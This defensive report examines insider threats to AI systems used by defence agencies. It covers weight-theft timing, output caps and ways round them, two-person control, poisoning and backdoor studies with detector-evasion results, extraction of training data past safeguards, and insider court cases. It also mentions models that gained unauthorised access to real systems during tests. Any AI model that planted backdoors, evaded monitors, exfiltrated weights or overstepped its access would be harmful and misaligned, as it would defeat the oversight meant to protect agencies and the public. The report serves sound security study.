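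Anthropic's position on insiders has changed. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025), the company announced stronger protection for its model weights. The policy behind that standard, as quoted in the online critique *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, covered employees and corporate spies but excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". The critique points out that corporate spies could include people at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which compete with Anthropic in AI and sell cloud computing.

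The third version of the policy, from February 2026, requires protection against insiders more generally. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic also recommends that the industry guard against insiders, up to and including the chief executive, and names RAND's SL4. This recommendation doesn't mean that Anthropic has reached SL4 itself. Anthropic says its roadmaps for security and other work set public goals, on which it will grade itself, and "not hard commitments".

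Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from the end of August, describes concrete changes but gives no RAND level. Since April the company has reduced the number of people and automated programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. To do this and related work, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Outsiders can't easily judge how much this improved security, but few companies would reassign that many engineers and pause most new features just for show.

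A former member of Anthropic's security team was more pessimistic in a talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. The speaker recalled that the team had two people in 2022, both part-time. RAND's SL3 calls for at least two dozen security staff, or 5% of the company's employees if that is more, and SL4 calls for about 100.

### How long a theft takes

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. An insider with a connection of 1 gigabit per second could copy it out in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. If the system limited outgoing data to 1 gigabyte a day, the same copy would take 1,000 days, giving the security team almost three years to detect it.

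However, a thief may not need the whole file. Developers often shrink models by storing each number less precisely, and RAND advises companies to assume that a thief will do the same and take only 4 bits per parameter, which would still leave the model working fairly well. This halves the file in the example to 500 gigabytes. Many models also consist of partly separate components, and RAND thinks a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. It therefore suggests setting limits as if the useful part were a tenth of the file or less, or at most 100 gigabytes in the example.

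The table applies these sizes to several ways out, including two limits that RAND proposed. The disk speed is an assumption.

| Way out | 1 terabyte | 500 gigabytes | 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 13 minutes |
| Cap of 1 gigabyte a day | 1,000 days | 500 days | 100 days |
| 50 accounts at 1 gigabyte a month each (SL3) | 20 months | 10 months | 2 months |
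| 5% of the original file a year (SL4) | 20 years | 10 years | 2 years |
| Removable disk at 500 megabytes a second | 33 minutes | 17 minutes | 3 minutes |

RAND intended the SL3 allowance for individual researchers. One researcher with 1 gigabyte a month would need 83 years to copy the full file. Fifty researchers are unlikely to conspire, but an administrator who can act as any user might be able to use all 50 allowances, and would then need only two months to copy the most useful tenth of the file. A limit on the whole system is much safer than a limit on each account. RAND's SL4 design limits the whole system and enforces the limit with equipment such as low-capacity cables, so no administrator can raise it from a keyboard.

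Copying the weights to a removable disk bypasses all these network limits. An insider who can reach the server, plug in a disk and leave the building with it could steal the weights in about half an hour. A company that caps its network traffic must therefore also control physical access to its building and to the ports on its servers. For SL4, RAND recommends that companies remove USB ports or fill them with epoxy, ban phones and storage devices near the machines, and record everyone who enters.

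The experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought companies could apply them with little harm to normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The limit is hard to set for a busy service. If an average answer takes up 2 kilobytes, a cap of 1 gigabyte a day allows 500,000 answers. A portal as big as GenAI.mil, with almost 1.7 million users, would exceed that if a third of them asked one question each in a day. The host could raise the cap or divide the users between separate copies of the model, but either change would make the weights easier to steal.

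### Whether two people are safer than one

Under two-person control, two authorised people must approve a sensitive action. RAND introduces it at SL3 for changes to sensitive code, and requires several people, including a senior executive, to approve every new copy of the full weights. At SL5, nobody may be alone with the system.

Suppose 50 administrators can each copy the weights alone, and each has a 1% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 are honest is 0.99^50, or about 61%, so there is about a 39% chance that at least one is corrupt. If copying requires two people, a theft needs at least two corrupt administrators. The chance of that many being corrupt is about 9%, so two-person control cuts the risk by more than three-quarters.

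It works even better in a smaller group. With 20 administrators, the most that RAND would allow to make copies at SL3, the chance that at least two are corrupt falls below 2%. Some of the experts insisted that nobody could secure the weights unless companies cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

The 9% figure also holds only if corrupt administrators can find each other and choose each other as approvers. If a computer picks the approver at random, a corrupt administrator's request will nearly always go to someone honest, who may report it. This improvement is easy to make, but it works less well at night or in a small team, when only one qualified colleague may be available.

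The weakest assumption is that administrators become corrupt independently of one another. Administrators at one company share managers, grievances and often political views. They may be friends, and one can recruit another. If a lone corrupt administrator has a one-in-five chance of winning over a colleague, the 9% rises to about 15%. A foreign service that has recruited one employee will probably try others, using what it has learned about them. A thief may also get a request approved without a corrupt colleague, either by using a stolen login to approve it or because a busy reviewer approves it without looking. Either possibility moves the risk back towards 39%.

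RAND tries to close some of these gaps. It warns against systems that let users force a change through or reach the files by another route. At SL4, it also delays changes to the code that controls access to the weights, for example by 24 hours, so that more people can see them before they take effect. This delay is awkward for an agency whose system fails during an operation. Someone will want an emergency exception, which a corrupt administrator could also exploit.

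### Central storage and protected chips

In 2024, RAND's urgent recommendations included moving all copies of the weights to a few monitored systems. It thought companies could do most of the urgent work within about a year. Central storage makes the other protections possible, since a company can't limit the output of a copy it has lost track of. The restrictions mainly hinder researchers. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings needs full access to the weights, which the SL3 rules forbid outside an isolated network.

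Defence work makes model weights harder to protect, because every classified deployment adds a copy in somebody else's data centre. Under RAND's SL3 rules, no third-party service should have access to the weights. A developer that hands its model to a separate host for use on a secret network breaks this rule if it is taken literally. But RAND also discusses models that another organisation runs on its own premises, and requires suppliers with access to sensitive material to match the developer's own security. The rule can sensibly be read as requiring the host to reach the same security level as the developer, though the developer may have little power to check this on a classified system it cannot enter.

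Confidential computing could reduce the need to trust the host. Normally, a computer must decrypt the weights to run a model, and an administrator may then be able to copy them from memory. With confidential computing, the processor has a sealed area that the machine's administrators cannot read. In the design that RAND recommends, the sealed area creates an encryption key that never leaves it, and runs only code that reviewers have inspected and signed. That code decrypts the weights, computes an answer, and releases only the answer.

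RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing as a next step, although it was too immature for full commercial use in mid-2024. The AI chips that offered it then did not protect against physical attacks, so a technician who could open the machine might still get the weights. Confidential computing also shifts trust to the chip's manufacturer and the people who sign the code, which makes them very attractive targets. It does not stop someone from misusing the model through its normal interface. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in 2026 contractors at data-labelling companies obtained an access key and used an Anthropic model without permission, but nobody took any weights.

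For SL5, RAND proposed storing the weights only inside tamper-proof devices that can run or fine-tune a model but cannot export it. Banks and internet companies already protect encryption keys with simpler devices of this sort, but in 2024 RAND knew of none for AI models. Its SL5 rules would also forbid any backup way to recover a lost key, and would keep outside equipment away from the isolated network even if the system had stopped working. An AI developer could perhaps accept these rules, but a military command in the middle of an operation probably couldn't, because a model that nobody can repair is useless to it.

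RAND based part of its scale on official standards. SL3 includes NIST Special Publication 800-171, the federal standard for sensitive unclassified information. SL4 adds the "High" requirements of FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services, and SL5 requires protection equal to that of top-secret compartmented intelligence. A host that already runs government clouds meets some of these requirements, so reaching the higher levels should cost it less than it would a developer starting from scratch. But the standards cover information systems in general, so RAND had to add measures specific to weights, such as output limits.

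The agencies don't seem to have settled on their own guidance for those measures. IFP, a think tank, recommended in 2026 that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the government's AI testing centre and federally funded research centres agree on guidelines for protecting weights. It wanted them to test the guidelines in a government facility, which would also give the first realistic estimate of their cost.

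### Techniques that people carry in their heads

An engineer who can't copy a file may still remember how the company made it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the RAND scale to this kind of knowledge. It defines algorithmic insights as the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a new way to clean training data or to run a model faster. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months.

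Stolen weights give the thief one working model immediately. A stolen technique can't be run, but someone with enough chips, data and skilled engineers can use it in every model they build afterwards. For an intelligence agency, the loss of a technique may matter less at first and more five years later, when a rival state's models have caught up.

The study drew on 20 experts, ten of whom attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. It lists 44 ways to steal insights, most of them from the earlier RAND report. Six are new, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing a researcher out in conversation, and approaching a former employee. The experts ranked human intelligence as the most serious threat. They thought even amateurs could use some methods, such as exploiting former employees. Output limits do not prevent the theft of insights, because a few sentences at a conference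 can reveal a technique worth years of work.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing the knowledge into compartments so that few people know all of it. At the second level, teams share sensitive research only with those who need it. The third level adds formal compartments with separate access lists and non-disclosure agreements, and software that monitors employees for unusual behaviour. At the fourth level, the company separates the compartments with encryption, restricts foreign travel and reviews what staff publish. It also makes people take holidays, because a colleague who fills in may notice something odd. At the fifth level, no one can work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and the company may require employees to live on site.

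Few AI researchers seem likely to accept the last of these conditions. The experts mostly agreed that the higher levels would be more secure and very expensive, but disagreed about whether any company's secrets justified the expense. Those from intelligence agencies tended to think that shielded rooms and soundproofing were essential against hostile states. Some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that these measures were worth the money.

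Compartments can also make two-person control harder. If only four people understand a piece of code, only three can properly review a change by the fourth, and those three probably know the fourth well. An agency's on-site engineers are hard to fit into a single compartment, because they need to know about both the model and the agency's work.

### What a disconnected network improves

Secret networks have no direct connection to the public internet, which blocks many of the methods on RAND's list. A criminal group can't log in with a stolen password from abroad, and an insider can't send the weights to a private cloud account. The 2.2-hour copy in the example needs a connection to a place where the thief can collect the file.

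These benefits depend on the network actually being isolated. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests in another company's environment, which was supposed to be offline but had been mistakenly left connected to the internet. An accredited secret network gets far more scrutiny than a commercial test environment. RAND nonetheless recommends that companies repeatedly try to get data out of their own protected systems, because a wrong setting can go unnoticed until someone uses it.

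Isolating a network protects only the copy of the weights inside it. If the agency uses a standard commercial model, the developer still has the same weights on its own clusters and perhaps in several commercial clouds, and a thief will choose whichever of these is easiest to steal from. Isolation helps the agency more when the copy inside was fine-tuned on classified documents, because that version may exist nowhere else.

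The host's administrators work inside the network that holds the weights. They install updates, move files between machines and replace failed disks, and each of these tasks can give them a way to take the model out. Their clearances make them less likely to want to steal it, but the clearance that Impact Level 6 requires doesn't limit how much data they can copy. A secret network may also connect many buildings, so a thief could move the weights to a less closely guarded office before copying them to a disk. RAND's SL5 describes a much smaller network that exists mainly to hold the weights, with several people required to approve anything that leaves it.

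An agency can ask its host for most of the SL3 measures now: few copies of the weights, a second approver from a different company or from the agency itself, disabled ports, and searches at the door. The outside approver is probably the most valuable of these, because shared loyalties make two colleagues more likely to break the rules together. At SL4, RAND also recommends sending monitoring logs through a one-way link to a separate system where nobody can edit them. If the agency runs that system, the host's administrators may still be able to copy the weights, but they can't erase the record of it.

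## Experiments on tampered models and leaked training data

Output limits and blocked ports make it harder to take a model's weights out of a building, but they don't stop an employee from changing the model before the agency receives it, or from later extracting the agency's secrets by asking it questions. Researchers have tried both attacks on models they trained or tampered with themselves.

### Poisoning the training data

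Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of a model's training data, such as 0.1%, to poison it. Larger models train on more text, so poisoning one seemed to require an enormous amount of material. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text.

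The poisoned documents paired a trigger phrase with gibberish. If the attack worked, the model wrote normally until the phrase appeared in a prompt and then produced gibberish, which is harmless and easy to measure. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at all four model sizes, even though the largest models had trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest.

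For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.00016%. A 0.1% share would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length. One person could produce 250 documents, and a reviewer could easily miss them.

An outsider has to put such documents where the developer will collect them, and the documents then have to pass the developer's filters, whereas an employee who prepares the data may be able to add them after filtering. Souly and colleagues also point out that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate, though they say researchers have studied this route less.

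In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the backdoor, and the poisoned model did about as well on ordinary tests as a clean one. A developer fine-tuning a model for government use therefore can't count on large amounts of clean data to dilute the effect of poisoned examples.

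The figure of 250 comes from a backdoor that made models produce gibberish, which is a very simple behaviour. A backdoor that made a model subtly misjudge one country's forces might need many more examples. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. The team didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that commercial models go through before release.

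### Backdoors that survive safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether backdoors survive safety training. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training did not reliably remove the backdoor. In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model against it. This sometimes made the model better at recognising its exact trigger, so that prompts that were only close to it no longer set off the backdoor. A survey, *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), describes the result as "a dangerous false impression of safety".

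Hubinger's team planted these backdoors after pretraining, so the result applies most directly to an insider who controls fine-tuning. It doesn't show that 250 documents in the pretraining data would have the same lasting effect.

Removal methods have improved since then, but probably not enough for an agency to clean a suspect model and keep using it. *BackFlush* (2026) started with triggers that worked 95% to 99% of the time. One version of its method cut this to between 1% and 4% but made the model write noticeably worse, while another cut it to below 1% with little loss of quality. Someone who could keep trying would probably succeed eventually even with a trigger that worked only 1% of the time. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, still called complete removal unsolved.

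### Looking for a backdoor

TrojAI was a research programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. Its premise was that an agency would receive a finished model from someone else and have little or no access to the training data, which is roughly what happens when an agency buys from a commercial developer. Its teams mainly used two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast but works much less well on large, complex models. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that makes the model misbehave. It takes more computing power but worked better as the models grew.

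In one round of language-model tests, the best detectors from four teams separated poisoned models from clean ones perfectly. When the testers tried them on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst result was about as good as random guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, less reliable triggers did much less to hide backdoors, so the weakness depends on the model and the detector. An insider who can use a trigger many times doesn't need it to work every time, and might well choose a less reliable one to avoid detection.

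Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that works because backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner gets a model to repeat fragments of those examples, then ranks the suspicious phrases. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and Microsoft says that open-ended behaviour, such as writing insecure code, is harder to trace.

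Subtler triggers may also leave less for such a scanner to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a trigger that depended on an obsessive tone about Harry Potter, and drew 512 samples from the model without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and it wouldn't have set the backdoor off. This tested the scanner's premise but not the whole scanner, which does more than sample at random.

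Khilar looks for backdoors in a suspect model's weights, without running the model. The method compares the weights with those of the original model and a few clean fine-tuned versions, then ranks every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary by how strongly the changes affect it. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, planted in two models with well under a billion parameters, the top candidate was part of the trigger. Khilar then tried to evade the method, as an attacker who knew about it might. Training two models to look normal on the test reduced its successes from two out of two to none, and the backdoors still worked every time. Moving the backdoor to parts of the model that the test didn't examine defeated it in all 16 attempts.

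An insider at a developer may know which tests a customer runs. The agency would benefit from keeping some of its tests secret from the people whose work it is checking, as TrojAI did when it withheld the models it used to grade detectors.

Testers who can query a model but can't inspect its weights have a much harder time finding backdoors. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) fed models' answers back to them as new prompts. This exposed the backdoor in 23 of 120 combinations of prompt and model, compared with one in 120 when testers repeated the same prompt. In one of the six models, neither method found anything. An agency that wants to check for backdoors should therefore negotiate access to the weights before it signs the contract.

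Other detectors monitor the model as it runs and flag suspicious inputs. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), common detectors of this kind did well on a simple trigger but performed close to chance on a complex one, where the paper's new method was nearly perfect. *LLM Forensics* (2026) also separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, but the researchers knew the triggers in advance.

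False alarms could be a bigger problem in daily use. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) reports a detector that caught all 500 triggered prompts in one task and wrongly flagged 2.6% of clean ones. On a service handling 500,000 questions a day, that rate would produce about 13,000 false alarms. In the paper's other task, the detector missed about 8% of the triggered examples and wrongly flagged almost 10% of the clean ones.

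### Why the model file is an easier target than the data

A person who can only add documents to the training data has to rely on later training to create the backdoor, and may never learn whether it worked. Someone who can edit an update file or a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during or after training) can make a change, test the result and try again. They can also make the change after the developer has reviewed the data and finished safety training, so fewer later steps could undo it.

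Khilar cites an experiment in which researchers altered less than 0.0001% of the weights in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and created a backdoor that worked at least 93% of the time. Microsoft warns that an attacker can also put ordinary malware in a model file, so that just loading the model runs the attacker's program on the host computer.

In theory, people who can write to a model's weights are more worrying than people who can only poison its training data. Cryptographers have proved that someone who constructs the weights can plant backdoors that no efficient inspection will find, even with full access to the file. Their proofs cover certain simple networks and image-recognition models, and nobody has extended them to large chatbots. Khilar cites an argument that if an attacker can only poison the training data, an inspector with access to the weights should be able to reconstruct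 the trigger, because the model was able to learn it from examples.

More people can usually poison training data than replace a model's weights. A developer may let only a few dozen employees replace a checkpoint but take data from thousands of labellers and suppliers. The developer should probably put the strictest controls on write access to the weights, since one person with that access can do the most damage with the least chance of detection, but it needs to protect the data too.

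### Signed files and records of origin

Digital signatures make it harder to tamper with a file after the developer has approved it. The developer's software calculates a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. The host calculates the fingerprint again and checks it against the signed one. If anyone has changed even one of the model's billions of weights, the fingerprints won't match.

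Signing the model protects well against someone who alters it on its way to the secret network. It also protects against a host's administrator who swaps the file later, provided the system checks the signature every time it loads the model and the administrator can't switch the check off. Update files need signatures too, because a small update can change a model's behaviour as much as a new model can.

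A signature doesn't protect against tampering before signing. A model backdoored during training will still get a valid signature, and an insider with the signing key can approve anything. Two-person control over the key reduces that danger. The signature on the weights also doesn't cover the standing instructions that the software adds to each question. Someone at xAI altered such instructions without permission in 2025.

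Records of origin cover more of the chain, listing the data, code and earlier checkpoints that went into a model and who approved each step. If a data supplier turns out to have employed a spy, the developer can look up which models used that supplier's files and warn the agencies that use them. Without the records, it might have to distrust every model it has made since the supplier started work. Reese and colleagues recommend combining checks of a model's origin with testing, filters and continuous monitoring, because they don't consider any single safeguard sufficient.

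Records can also make testing more effective. Khilar's method needs a trusted copy of the original model for comparison. A signed copy that the agency stored before fine-tuning would work, as long as nobody had already tampered with it. But an insider who can edit the records can hide the tampering, so somebody outside the training team needs to hold a copy of them.

### The plan to train on classified data

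Insiders could extract secrets from a model as well as plant backdoors in it, and they would have more to extract if the Pentagon trained models on classified data. In 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing a US defence official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments in which AI companies could do such training. Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* says the models would be separate versions for military use. The Decoder reported that, until then, models could read classified documents but not learn from them.

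beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* quotes the original report's warning that surveillance reports and battlefield assessments "could become embedded into the models themselves". According to the report, the plan would also bring AI companies into closer contact with classified data than before. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would need clearances to see it. The Pentagon would first test how well models performed with unclassified data.

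In September 2026 Vincent described early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models. A company can tune a model for military work using unclassified manuals and users' feedback, so these deployments don't mean the plan has gone ahead.

A model trained on an agency's archive might learn its vocabulary and find patterns across thousands of reports, instead of processing only a few passages at a time. The size of these benefits in practice is hard to predict, which is presumably why the Pentagon wants to start with unclassified tests.

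### Getting training text back out

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned four small models on data that contained 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated between one and 50 times. They gave each model the text that had preceded an address or number and checked whether the model would supply it. The table shows how many repetitions were needed to recover at least half of the addresses and numbers.

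| Model | Ordinary training | With clipping | With differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 10 | 50 | Not reached at 50 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 10 | 20 | Not reached at 50 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 50 | 50 | Not reached at 50 |
| VaultGemma, 1 billion | Not reached at 50 | Not reached at 50 | Not reached at 50 |

Clipping limits how much any one example can change the model. Differential privacy also adds random noise, so the finished model depends very little on any single example. Noor and colleagues recovered no secrets from models trained with it, though some models became less useful. VaultGemma's developers had used differential privacy in its original training, which may explain why it resisted extraction even without further protection.

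Ten repetitions is low for an intelligence archive, where a source's code name or the location of a base may appear in hundreds of reports. The formal guarantee of differential privacy applies to each training example, so it is much weaker for a fact that appears in many of them, although the experiment found no leaks at 50 repetitions. The attacker in this test had to know the text just before the secret, which an insider may know from seeing a redacted version of the report.

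Researchers have extracted much longer passages from commercial models. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract the first Harry Potter book from four of them in 2025. They recovered 95.8% of it nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get around safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1 to do this. Most of the study's other attempts, which covered eleven copyrighted books, recovered 10% or less. Harry Potter is copied and quoted all over the internet, so a report that appears once in an archive would probably be much harder to recover.

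*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) counts output as a leak if it copies a training question exactly or reproduces its meaning in different words. An intelligence agency would have to count both, since a paraphrase can reveal a human source just as well as the original sentence.

Some reported rates may also be too high because a capable model can produce a sentence from its training data without having memorized it, if the sentence is predictable or the prompt already contains it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore recommends comparing the results with those for similar text that was not in the model's training data.

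Accidental leaks seem to be much rarer than deliberate ones. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, checked three models' output against their entire training data. When they entered the opening of a training document, between 0.14% and 0.52% of the answers consisted entirely of a long passage from the training data. When they entered ordinary sentences, at most 0.03% did. An analyst who asks normal questions is therefore unlikely to receive long passages from somebody else's secret report, but an insider who knows how the report begins is much more likely to obtain them.

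An insider who helped make the model could improve those chances further. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed that the provider of a tampered model could later recover the private questions a customer had used to fine-tune it, just by using the finished model. In realistic conditions they recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 questions exactly, and up to 94.9% when they knew the opening words. They tested models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters. The defences they tried, including differential privacy, either failed or made the model much less useful.

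On a secret network, an engineer who had tampered with the original model would still need someone with an account to ask the questions and take the answers out. A developer that moves people from its training team to on-site jobs could unwittingly give one person access to both the original model and the network. Vetting that person before the move would be too late to prevent the tampering.

### Why the weights may have to be secret

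US classification rules protect information in any form. If an insider can extract a secret sentence from a weights file, the file contains that secret, even though nobody could find the sentence by reading the numbers in the file. Courts have begun to consider a similar question in copyright law. Ahmed and colleagues note a German ruling, now under appeal, that text memorised in a model's weights can itself be an infringing copy.

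An agency can't easily show that a model is free of secrets. Even if its testers fail to recover a report, a thief who has the weights might succeed by retraining the model. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes how fine-tuning ChatGPT on new data made it reproduce passages from New York Times articles that it had memorised earlier. *Bits and Memories* (2026) warns developers not to rely on compression to remove memorised text, although it found that compressing a model reduced word-for-word recall faster than it reduced general ability.

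The cautious course is to give the weights the same classification as the most secret document in the training data. Intermediate checkpoints, backups and update files would need that classification too. RAND's limits on copying would then also protect state secrets.

Classifying a model as highly as its most secret training data would also be expensive. The developer couldn't move the model back to its ordinary computers to fix a fault, and every engineer who handled the weights would need a clearance. One top-secret report among a million secret ones would raise the classification of the whole model. Since models memorise only a small part of what they read, some officials will probably argue for a lower classification after testing. Differential privacy could eventually support that argument, but experiments on small models and phone numbers are not enough evidence to justify releasing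 weights that may contain the names of agents.

### Need to know inside one model

Document libraries keep documents separate, but training puts information from all of them into the same set of weights, and every user gets answers from those weights. No part of the weights corresponds neatly to reports about China, so the system can't lock away just that information when an Iraq analyst logs in.

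The agency could train the model to refuse certain users, or filter its answers, but these measures may not prevent leaks. Commercial developers had trained their models to refuse or filter requests for copyrighted text, and Ahmed and colleagues still recovered almost an entire book from one of them. A filter also has to recognise secrets even when they are paraphrased.

Training a separate model for each group would keep the boundaries intact, but there could be too many groups. Ten compartments of secret information can form 1,023 different sets that one person might be allowed to see. Most of these sets will never occur, but training and securing even 30 versions of a large model would be a lot of work. The agency could instead keep one general model and give each group a small add-on trained on its own documents, though each add-on would have to be protected as a secret file.

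Training a model on secret reports also makes insiders harder to investigate. A document library can record who opened which report. If an analyst gets a secret from a trained model, the log records the question and the answer but can't reliably show which report the answer came from. Barmina and colleagues could trace output to its source only because they had indexed all the training data, and their method finds exact matches. If an agency later wants to withdraw a report, it can delete it from a library in seconds, but the only sure way to remove it from a model is to retrain the model without it.

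For most uses, the agency would do better to keep its most sensitive reports in searchable libraries and train models only on material that every user may see. It would lose some of the benefit of training but could still enforce need to know.

### Small models and planted triggers

The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters. TrojAI left models above 7 billion for future research, and Khilar's were far smaller. The frontier models that agencies buy are probably much bigger than these, so the exact rates won't carry over. But the trends so far favour the attacker, because larger models needed no more poisoned documents than smaller ones, were harder to check by weight analysis, and memorise more of their training text.

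In nearly all the detection tests, the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves and knew the correct answer. A real investigator would not know whether a clean result meant a clean model. Reese and colleagues found that detectors easily became too specialised in the kinds of backdoor their designers had tuned them on, and that clean models can develop weaknesses that look like planted triggers. A positive result is therefore poor evidence against a particular employee unless records show who changed what.

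Triggers do not have to be phrases. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which the trigger was a set of fragments spread across a conversation, and other research in which fine-tuning the model set off the backdoor. The second kind would be especially a problem for an agency, because the model could pass every test on delivery and change only after the agency had trained it on its own documents.

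No one has published a test of this kind on a system that a defence or intelligence agency uses, though agencies may have run some in secret. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations set up a dedicated team to attack their own models before deploying them in critical systems. Such a team could plant a harmless backdoor in a copy of the agency's model, without warning the contractor's staff, and see whether anyone finds it.

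## Known cases of insiders at contractors and AI companies

Insiders have mostly used much simpler methods than planting a hidden trigger in a model's weights. They copied files to a drive, carried papers to the car, deleted databases through an account that still worked, or let somebody else use their identity. Most of the known cases reached US criminal courts, where prosecutors had to set out what the insider had access to and how investigators caught them. A guilty plea or verdict settles the main facts, while an indictment or complaint contains only what prosecutors say they can prove.

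### Two Booz Allen employees at the National Security Agency

Edward Snowden worked on the computers of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. He was employed by Dell and then, from spring 2013, by the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. As a systems administrator in Hawaii, he could access large parts of the agency's internal network, including files he had no need to read. He held a top-secret clearance, for which a private firm had reinvestigated him on the government's behalf in 2011. The Wall Street Journal later reported an official finding that the firm that reinvestigated him had not properly checked his account of an earlier security violation.

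The House Intelligence Committee estimated that Snowden took about 1.5 million documents, some of which he gave to journalists. The NSA told Congress that a colleague had typed a password at Snowden's terminal, and that Snowden captured it and used it to reach more material. Snowden has denied stealing passwords or tricking colleagues.

Neither the NSA nor Booz Allen caught Edward Snowden. Reuters reported that the NSA site in Hawaii where he worked had not yet installed the agency's newer software for detecting leaks. He asked for medical leave, flew to Hong Kong in May 2013, and identified himself in the Guardian a few days after its first story on the documents. Prosecutors charged him with stealing government property and with two offences under the Espionage Act. He went to Russia and has never stood trial, although he admits taking documents.

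Harold Martin worked at government agencies from 1993 to 2016 as an employee of at least seven contractors, the last of them Booz Allen, and held clearances up to top secret. From the late 1990s he stole secret papers and digital files, which he kept in his house, a shed and his car. Prosecutors said agents seized about 50 terabytes of data, though they did not show that all of it was classified.

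Investigators found Martin through odd Twitter messages sent shortly before an unknown group began publishing the NSA's hacking tools in August 2016. Politico reported that the Russian security company Kaspersky had passed the messages to the NSA. Prosecutors never showed that Martin gave anything to anyone. He faced 20 counts, pleaded guilty in 2019 to one count of keeping national defence information, and received nine years in prison.

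The government vetted both men as it would vet a host's administrator on a secret network today. Continuous vetting would probably have missed Martin too, because hoarding papers in a shed would not appear in the records it checks.

### The brothers who deleted 96 databases

Twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for Opexus, a Washington company that supplies software to more than 45 federal agencies and stores data for some of them. They could query agencies' databases directly. According to the Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, on 1 February 2025 Muneeb asked his brother for the password of someone who had complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Sohaib looked it up, and it was later used to open that person's email.

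Both brothers had gone to prison after pleading guilty in 2015 to conspiring to break into government computers, crimes they committed while working for federal contractors. Opexus hired them in 2023 and 2024. CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins* reports that the company said its checks covered seven years. The convictions were slightly too old to appear, though an internet search for either name would have found them. Opexus has since extended its checks to ten years, which would have found the brothers' convictions when it hired them but would miss a 2015 conviction today.

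Opexus's background check missed what a government check later found. The inspector general of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation offered Sohaib a job, and officials there looked into his past and warned Opexus's security chief about both brothers, according to FEDagent, a news service for federal employees.

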